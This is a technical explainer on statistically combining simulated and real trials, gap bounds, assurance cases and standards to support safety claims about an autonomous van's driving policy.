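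SureSim's intervals are more conservative, so they save fewer real trials. For the diffusion policy, the variances alone suggest a saving of more than 40% of real trials, but the guaranteed intervals saved just over 25%. For a safety claim, the guarantee is worth the extra real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a later framework for testing robot arms, uses a simpler version of the method with separate intervals for the rectifier and the simulator's average. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, that version needed many more simulated runs to narrow the interval.

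### Adding a bound on the gap to a simulated result

Another approach is to find an upper bound on the difference between simulation and reality and add it to the simulated result. For failure rates,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + largest possible difference.

If the van's simulated failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the real rate differs from it by at most 2 percentage points, the real rate is at most 2.1%. The developers need 2,995 simulated runs without a failure to support the 0.1% bound. With 100 times as many, they could lower that bound to 0.001%, but the bound on the real rate would still be 2.001%. If the simulated bound and the bound on the difference each hold with 95% confidence, the bound on the real rate holds with at least 90% confidence.

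Paired trials are a poor way to establish the 2%. The developers would need 149 pairs to show, with 95% confidence, that the real van fails where the simulated one passes in less than 2% of trials, even if no such pair occurred. If the real van passed all 149 trials, those trials alone would support a failure rate below 2%, and including the simulated results would make the bound slightly worse.

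A bound on the gap is more useful if developers can measure it once and reuse it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, scored how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed, with a negative score for failure. The lowest expected score in simulation was 0.014, a narrow pass. The largest difference between simulated and real scores in their laboratory was 0.105, so the real score could be as low as

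0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091.

The robot failed in the laboratory, with a worst result of −0.045, probably because its motors weakened as the battery ran down. Akella and colleagues write that they expected failure because the bound was negative, but a negative bound only means that failure is possible, and the robot could still have passed every test.

The same researchers measured the gap over single time steps in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They compared a simple model with small wheeled robots in 600 random situations and took the largest difference. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of differences are no larger than the one they took, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They added random errors up to that size to every simulated step and looked for a controller that still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The chosen controller succeeded in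 all 40 further tests on the real robots, and a similar one for a four-legged robot succeeded in all 10 of its tests.

Those results support real success rates of at least 93% and 74%. The 99% does not apply to real runs, because the bound covers 99.5% of single steps and a run could last up to 200 steps. A run that long could easily contain an error larger than any the researchers simulated.

### Simulation-gap functions

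A single bound for every situation is wasteful if the simulator is accurate in some situations and inaccurate in others. In March 2026, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, described a bound γ(x, u) that depends on the robot's state x and the command u. For each component of the state, such as position or heading, it satisfies

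| average next value in the detailed simulator − next value in the simple model | ≤ γ(x, u).

They ran a detailed simulator 1,000 times for each pair of sampled state and command, and compared the average outcome with the simple model's prediction. They fitted γ to lie above all the differences, then added margins for sampling error and for the states between the samples. For these margins, they assumed that the simulator's random variation has a known limit and that its average outcome changes only gradually from one state to the next.

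The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier version of the method ignored randomness in the simulator, and its controller collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The controller based on the new bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

Sangeerth and colleagues state a guarantee of 95.95% for the robot's average path. That path can be safe even when every run crashes, for example if half the runs swerve left into one wall and half swerve right into another. The proof also has a weakness. It bounds the sampling error separately for each state and command, but the guarantee requires the bound to hold at every step of the robot's path.

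The experiment measured the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, using no real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. Adding their bound to a simulated result therefore gives a claim about the detailed simulator, and developers would need a further bound to extend that claim to reality.

### Dejavu's test for a new policy

Developers who already have a safe policy in use can avoid bounding the gap. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for deciding whether to replace such a policy with a new one trained in simulation. The decision uses only real runs of the old policy, so developers don't have to try the new one in the real world first.

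The method reweights those runs by importance sampling. Earlier uses in driving needed the probability of each road condition, but here the weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities, which the developers can calculate exactly. Suppose that in some situation the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. A run in which the van braked there counts 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 times, and a run in which it did not counts 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 times. These ratios multiply over a run, so its weight can become very large.

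Each run also has a cost, such as the time a robot spends in a hazardous area, with later steps counting for less. Dejavu uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's average cost, using a betting method like SureSim's. If the bound is below the limit, the developers deploy the new policy. They can check the bound after every batch of runs without weakening the guarantee.

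To allow for repeated attempts, Dejavu divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. In its basic form, the first test gets 1/2 of the allowance, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1. In the experiments, the total allowance was 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 90% chance that no policy ever deployed exceeds the limit on average cost.

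The guarantee holds no matter how poor the simulator is. A poor simulator produces new policies that are unsafe or only just safe, and these fail the test or need more real data to pass it. Tangri and Calliess also derive a bound on the gap, but only to analyse how much data a test needs. The bound is too loose to use for approving policies in practice. With their settings, an average difference of 0.001 in the probabilities of each step allows the total cost to differ by up to 9.9, while the highest cost limit in their experiments was 8.

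Dejavu was tested in three environments, with 20 repetitions in each. It stayed within its allowance for unsafe policies and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A fourth method, which trained the policy directly in the environment where it would be used, earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. The "real" environment was a simulation with different settings, such as stronger motors. Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm a 90% guarantee, since even 20 successes out of 20 would support a success rate of only 86%.

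The experiments did not fully meet the method's assumptions either. Dejavu caps the weights, but its guarantee requires that no weight reach the cap, because capping makes the new policy look better than it is. The guarantee needs 100% of the weight to remain after capping, and the average share that remained was 80%, 92% and 98% in the three environments. The results are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

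Dejavu also needs a lot of real data. In two of the environments, it used an average of about nine million steps of driving by the old policies. A new policy must closely resemble the old one, because runs in which the van never brakes at a junction contain no evidence about what happens when it does.

### Sampling, pairing and changes to the policy

These methods all assume that the real data come from the conditions the claim is about. Suppose the simulator overstates the van's success rate by 2 percentage points by day and 30 at night, and 10% of trips are at night. Its average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 points. If the developers run all their paired trials by day, they will correct for only 2 points, and if they run half of them at night, they will correct for 16. They should choose the paired conditions at random from the operational profile, or reweight the results to match it.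 Luo and colleagues acknowledge that testers tend to collect data from interesting or risky situations, which violates this assumption.

SureSim and Sim2Val also depend on each paired simulation closely matching its real trial. Random mismatches, such as a parcel placed two centimetres from its simulated position, lower the correlation and make the estimate less precise. It is worse if developers prepare the paired simulations more carefully than the others. For example, they might measure the road's friction after each real run and enter it into the matching simulation, but use a standard value in the 5,000 further runs. The pairs would then measure the bias of a more accurate simulator than the one that produced the main results.

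The paired trials measure the simulator's bias for one policy, so the developers need new paired trials after retraining it. Dejavu can reuse old real runs to assess a new policy, but it assumes that the real environment stays the same, so runs from summer would not be suitable for assessing a policy for winter.

### Failures that no paired trial contains

Suppose the real van fails on 0.1% of trips because a low sun reflects off wet asphalt and blinds its camera, and the simulator does not model such reflections. Fifty paired trials have a 95% chance of containing no such failure, and 1,000 have a 37% chance. If the van passes every real and simulated run, the rectifier is zero, and the estimated failure rate is zero with a standard error of zero. Millions of further simulated runs would not change this. After 1,000 real successes, the developers can validly conclude only that the failure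 rate is below 0.3%, which they could have concluded without the simulator.

The SureSim formula may not help even if the simulator does model the reflections. When failures are rare, the formula improves on real trials alone only if there are fewer disagreements than real failures. Suppose that in a million pairs the real van and the simulated van each fail 1,000 times, but both fail in only 400 pairs. They then disagree in 600 + 600 = 1,200 pairs, which is more than the 1,000 real failures, so the combined estimate is less precise than the real results alone, even though the simulator's overall failure rate is exactly right.

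A continuous measurement can show whether the simulator is accurate before a failure occurs. If the simulated van passes pedestrians at the same distances as the real one, that is some evidence that the simulator represents the van's steering and braking well. But this agreement comes from ordinary runs, and the simulator may still be wrong in the rare conditions that lead to a collision. Luo and colleagues' method applies to averages, and they list extending it to the worst outcomes as future work.

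Developers can also run more of their paired trials in conditions where they expect the simulator to be wrong, and reweight the results. Badithela and colleagues suggest this as an extension of SureSim. For the van, this could mean staging 100 paired trials on wet roads in low sun instead of waiting for that combination to occur. The developers would first have to suspect that the combination matters, and they would have no reason to suspect it from the results of a simulator that doesn't model reflections.

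## What a robustness claim may say

Whether a fault in a simulator matters depends on what the developers want to claim, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend evaluating simulators against specific claims. A simulator that leaves out reflections from wet asphalt cannot show how often they will blind the van's camera, but it may still be good enough to show that the van brakes too late for a pedestrian on a dry afternoon.

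### Four claims about the same van

Developers can make four kinds of claim from simulated runs. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Simulator faults that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| This failure exists | One failed run, and a check that the simulator did not cause the failure | Any fault that plays no part in this failure |
| Version A is better than version B | Runs of both versions in the same conditions | Errors that affect both versions equally |
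| The component passes in these stated conditions | Enough runs in every condition, and evidence that the simulator is accurate there | Errors outside those conditions, and errors that make the tests too hard |
| The failure rate in real use is below a figure | All of the above for the stated conditions, plus the operational profile, the agent population and real trials of this policy | Only errors whose effect on the failure rate the developers can limit |

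Developers can claim that a failure exists without knowing how often it happens, and they can find it by any method, including a search in unrealistically hostile traffic. They have to rule out a false alarm first, for example by staging the same event on a track with a dummy.

Comparing two versions requires more runs. Suppose the developers run versions 4.1 and 4.2 of the van's policy in the same 2,000 simulated contexts. Both versions fail in 30 contexts, only version 4.1 fails in another 30, and only version 4.2 fails in 10. The comparison depends on the 40 contexts where the results differ. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. If the simulated roads are slightly too slippery, both versions fail more often, but version 4.2 probably still fails less often than version 4.1. A simulation error that favours one version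 is more serious because it can change the ranking, as happened with several planners when researchers changed the simulated traffic.

Developers who claim that a component passes under stated conditions don't need to know how common those conditions are, but the simulator has to be accurate in all of them. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) uses the term "validity domain" for the operating conditions in which a simulation model is sufficiently valid. It proposes writing these conditions as formal contracts, so that developers can check whether a test stays within them.

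The developers also have to fix the list of conditions before testing. As with repeated attempts at a hidden test, a van whose failure rate is just above the limit in each of 20 conditions will pass about one of them by luck if each is tested at 95% confidence. Developers who reported only that condition would be making a false claim at a stated confidence of 95%.

### Zero failures in 3,000 runs

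Developers usually support a low failure rate with a series of runs that contains no failures. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), also works for runs, with R as the probability of completing one run without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, it gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995 runs.

A convenient approximation at 95% confidence is n = 3/p, where p is the limit on the failure rate.

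A van can easily fail this test even if it meets the requirement. A van with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.0017%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit. The developers can instead plan a longer test that allows one failure. This takes about 4,740 runs and raises the chance of passing from 22% to 31% for a van with a 0.05% failure rate.

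Testers must choose between these tests in advance. If they start with the shorter test and extend it only after seeing a failure, a van whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Runs that share an error

The formula requires independent runs, but simulated runs often have a lot in common. Suppose the developers do 3,000 runs on 30 simulated streets, and a street's layout almost entirely determines whether the van succeeds. The runs then provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones, which is enough to claim a failure rate below 9.5%, not below 0.1%.

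The developers can fix this by generating more streets, but that won't fix an error in the simulator itself, because every run contains it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits something that makes the real van fail on 1% of trips. If the van then passes 3,000 simulated runs, or even 3 million, the assessor should still put the chance at 10%, because the runs would have looked the same with or without the omission.

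Real trials would be informative because their results depend on whether the omission exists. If it exists, the van has only a 5% chance of completing 300 real trips without a failure. If the van completes them all, and would hardly ever fail for any other reason, the assessor can lower the probability that the omission exists from 10% to about 0.5%. Three hundred real trips can therefore support this claim more strongly than 3 million simulated ones.

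### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

To estimate a failure rate in real use, developers have to combine results from conditions that occur with different frequencies. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a way to do this for image classifiers:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
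2. Use operational data to estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i.
3. Test the classifier on random inputs from each cell to estimate λᵢ, the share that it gets wrong.
4. Calculate the overall failure rate, λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

This is the same kind of weighted average as the van's 0.57% failure rate, but over thousands of cells instead of three weather and light conditions. The method also combines the uncertainty in all the estimates into an upper bound on λ.

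Dong and colleagues first tried it on artificial datasets of points in a square. In the main example, the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 cells.

| Dataset | Errors on ordinary test points | Failure rate estimated from cells |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
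| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points represent real use, both columns estimate the same quantity, so they should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues interpret the lower figure in the main example as a sign that the classifier is robust. A less favourable explanation is that the method misses errors in empty cells. When a cell contains no data, nobody knows its correct label, so the method uses the label that the classifier gives most often there. A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score for it. This would explain why the two columns differ most for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling rule is a strong assumption if the classifier does very badly in some regions.

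The printed upper bounds also need checking. For the main example, the bound is only 0.0008 percentage points above the estimate. This bound follows from the printed formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the bound should be about 0.88% instead of 0.49%.

Camera images make the method much harder to apply. An image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 numbers, so even dividing the range of each number into two intervals would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test the classifier on small variations of randomly selected images and weight each result by how common such images are.

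This weighting appears to count frequency twice. If the images come from real operation, common scenes already make up more of the selection. Suppose 90% of images show pipes, which the classifier gets wrong 1% of the time, and 10% show oil barrels, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. The true error rate is 1.9%. If both groups are equally varied, weighting the selected images by frequency again gives

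(0.9² × 1% + 0.1² × 10%) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.1%.

Equal weights would have given the right answer.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other objects in a tank. They traced how a misclassified object could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it was inspecting. Training the classifier on deliberately altered images lowered its estimated error rate. In a second study, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. The same kind of training lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, which the researchers present as a warning that making a classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy on normal images too much. Judging whether an estimated error rate is low enough also requires a safety target. For the underwater vehicle, the researchers suggest the record of human divers but note that the data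 may not exist.

The method also treats successive inputs as independent, but consecutive frames from a moving camera are nearly identical. For a driving policy, developers could use contexts as cells and complete runs as tests, but each added dimension would multiply the number of cells.

### A weak claim and a defensible one

Suppose the developers run version 4.2 of the van's policy 12,000 times in the scenario where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry. They do 3,000 runs for each combination of dry or wet road and daylight or street lighting. The van never touches the pedestrian, and the smallest gap in any run is 0.6 metres. The developers then repeat 40 randomly chosen runs on a track with a dummy, 10 in each condition. The real van never touches the dummy, but it stops up to 0.4 metres further forward than the simulated one.

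A weak claim about these results would be:

> The van is robust to pedestrians and bad weather. It avoided every collision in 12,000 tests.

The number is correct, but a reader could easily think that the tests took place on real streets, or that they included snow and children. A more defensible claim would be:

> In version 7.1 of the simulator, a van driven by version 4.2 of the driving policy touches a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry in fewer than 0.1% of runs. This claim holds with 95% confidence in each of four conditions, which combine a dry or wet road with daylight or street lighting. The pedestrian is an adult who starts 8 to 20 metres ahead of the van and moves at 1 to 3 metres per second. The van passes 0.5 to 2 metres from the lorry. The developers drew these values uniformly from their ranges. The pedestrian keeps going in 80% of runs and stops halfway in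 20%, which matches video recordings from the town. In 40 matching track runs, the real van stopped at most 0.4 metres farther along than the simulated one. The claim excludes low sun, unlit streets, snow, wet leaves, children and groups of pedestrians, and it does not give a failure rate for real trips.

Even this claim leaves room for a serious weakness. In each condition, about 0.1% of runs combine the nearest tenth of the distances, the fastest tenth of the speeds and the narrowest tenth of the gaps to the lorry. A set of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of including none of these cases, so the van could hit the pedestrian in every such case and still pass in that condition. The developers should search these cases separately for failures.

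The track runs are limited evidence too. With 95% confidence, at least 92% of the differences in stopping position are no larger than the biggest one observed, 0.4 metres. Up to 8% could therefore be larger, which matters in a run where the simulated van stopped only 0.6 metres short.

The developers must also justify how they measured contact. If the simulator records positions ten times a second, a van at 30 km/h moves 83 centimetres between records, so a program that checks only those positions might miss a brief contact. According to guidance from the University of York, processing a simulator's output for monitoring can lose precision in this way.

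### The claim in an assurance case

In an assurance case, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, and an argument is the rule that links it to the evidence, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Dong and colleagues turn each assumption in the argument into a side-claim that needs its own justification. For the van, the result might look like this:

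| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In each of the four conditions, fewer than 0.1% of runs end in contact |
| Main evidence | Records of the 12,000 simulated runs |
| Side-claim: the runs are independent | Every run uses a new random seed and restarts the simulator |
| Side-claim: the simulator is accurate enough in these conditions | Stopping positions in the 40 track runs |
| Side-claim: simulated pedestrians behave like those in the town | Video recordings of 500 crossings |
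| Counter-evidence | Version 4.1 hit a pedestrian who was carrying a large box |
| Response | The developers exclude pedestrians with large loads until they have tested version 4.2 with them |

The case should include counter-evidence so that reviewers know what might overturn the claim. Otherwise, developers could keep adding successful runs while ignoring a known problem. Dong and colleagues require developers who use simulation in a safety argument to justify the simulator's accuracy, cover enough scenarios, and do at least some real-world testing.

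The claim about pedestrians is one small part of an argument that the whole van is safe. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines such an argument for systems that keep learning after deployment. Developers must show that the system is in a safe configuration and that it can change its behaviour without creating new hazards. If it cannot change safely, it must be able to move safely into a fail-safe state with limited functions. The pedestrian claim is evidence that version 4.2 is a safe configuration in one scenario. The developers need separate evidence that the van can pull over safely.

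Bragg and Habli suggest letting a system learn in a simulated environment, where its mistakes harm nobody. They warn that differences between the simulated and real environments, including differences in social values, complicate this.

A safety case can mislead readers who overlook the context of its main claim. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that follows spoken-style instructions such as "turn left". The main claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. The attached context states that it runs in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, and that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The claim therefore concerns simulated roads, but someone who read it without the context could think it covered real ones. "Randomly" is also too vague to describe an agent population,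 because it does not specify which behaviours occur or how often.

Yu and colleagues split the case into two requirements that ordinary driving tests lack. The model must reject dangerous instructions and accept safe ones, in situations such as overtaking and reversing. A model that refused every instruction would meet the first requirement but could not transport passengers.

### What the standards ask for

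Three current standards are relevant to the van's case. UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), is still the latest. The standard prescribes topics that a safety case must address, and it covers the qualification of tools, which would include a simulator. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on test environments for AI, interprets the standard as requiring evidence that developers can map to specific claims, with explicit assumptions. An independent assessor must check the case for completeness and traceability but may work for the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's main contributors.

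*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot cope with glare. It has separate clauses on known and unknown scenarios and on the risk that remains from each. The van's 12,000 runs are evidence about a known scenario, so the developers need other evidence about unknown ones. ISO began studying a working draft of a new edition in July 2026, but the 2022 edition remains in force.

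ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the older car standards to learned components. It covers virtual versus physical testing and how numerical targets and other arguments support a safety case. Its introduction states that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for it to give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers must therefore construct a safety argument for their own project, and cannot satisfy the standard just by completing a fixed number of simulated runs.

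They also have to justify the limit itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. For the van, this means explaining why 0.1% is low enough. If pedestrians step out from behind lorries 1,000 times a year across the fleet, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one collision a year.

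### When a claim expires

The claim covers version 4.2 and is no longer useful after retraining, because a retrained network can behave differently anywhere in the range. The developers can easily repeat the 12,000 simulated runs, but they must also repeat the track runs. The problem is worse when a product depends on another company's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that such a model can change without notice, so the product's developers cannot keep the configuration they tested.

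A simulator update does not change the van, and the old results remain correct for version 7.1. But if the update fixes braking that was too strong on wet roads, the developers have learned that half of their runs were too easy. They must repeat those runs even if the policy is the same. They also shouldn't compare an old policy's results in version 7.1 with a new policy's in version 7.2, because the update could account for any difference.

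Traffic can change without the developers doing anything. Suppose the share of pedestrians who stop halfway rises from 20% to 40%. Only 600 of the 3,000 runs in each condition included such pedestrians, so those runs support a failure rate of about 0.5% for them. If every failure involved a pedestrian who stops, the overall rate could be as high as

0.4 × 0.5% = 0.2%.

The same successful runs therefore no longer support the 0.1% limit.

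Developers can detect some of these changes by measuring performance in operation. In UL 4600, a "safety performance indicator" is a measurement with a threshold that developers attach to a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) demonstrates this with a network that detects construction cones. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Herd and Heinemann then ran it in a simulator, examined ten frames at a time, and counted a violation whenever it missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame.

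If the new frames had simply been added to the test results, one violation in ten frames would have lowered the confidence score from 0.9558 to 0.9555. This response was considered too slow for a safety warning, so the method adds an immediate penalty for violations. The score then recovers gradually during periods without violations. It can prompt an investigation, but it is not the probability that the claim is true.

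The indicator counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would raise confidence in the cone detector. It also requires the true number of cones, which is available in a simulator but not on the road. Herd and Heinemann suggest reducing confidence over time when no new evidence arrives, so that old results count for less. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise has clauses on re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically and on approving a system again after retraining.

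### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Exclusions protect pedestrians only if the van detects when it is in an excluded condition. To detect low sun, it could compare its direction of travel with the sun's position at that time. For conditions that nobody listed, it needs a more general method, such as out-of-distribution detection, in which a program compares the current input with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a related monitor that checks whether an AI component stays within explicit limits and moves the system into a safe state if it does not.

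Learned policies usually give no sign that they are in an unfamiliar situation, and these methods address that weakness. But an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily dangerous. Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, compared several detectors for reinforcement learning and found it difficult to distinguish harmless novelty from potentially unsafe novelty. They also found that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how researchers define "unknown".

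Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 trips include a dangerous unfamiliar condition. A detector that catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips will produce 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The van would pull over about 11 times for each real danger. If pulling over in traffic is itself risky, the detector could make the van less safe overall. Developers could still use recordings from the alarms to add conditions to their tests.

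Some dangerous conditions, such as black ice, look familiar, so a detector that compares camera images will probably miss them. The policy may also fail in ordinary conditions that were well represented in training, where such a detector is not designed to raise an alarm. Testers can measure a figure like the 90% detection rate only on unfamiliar conditions that they thought of or happened to record.
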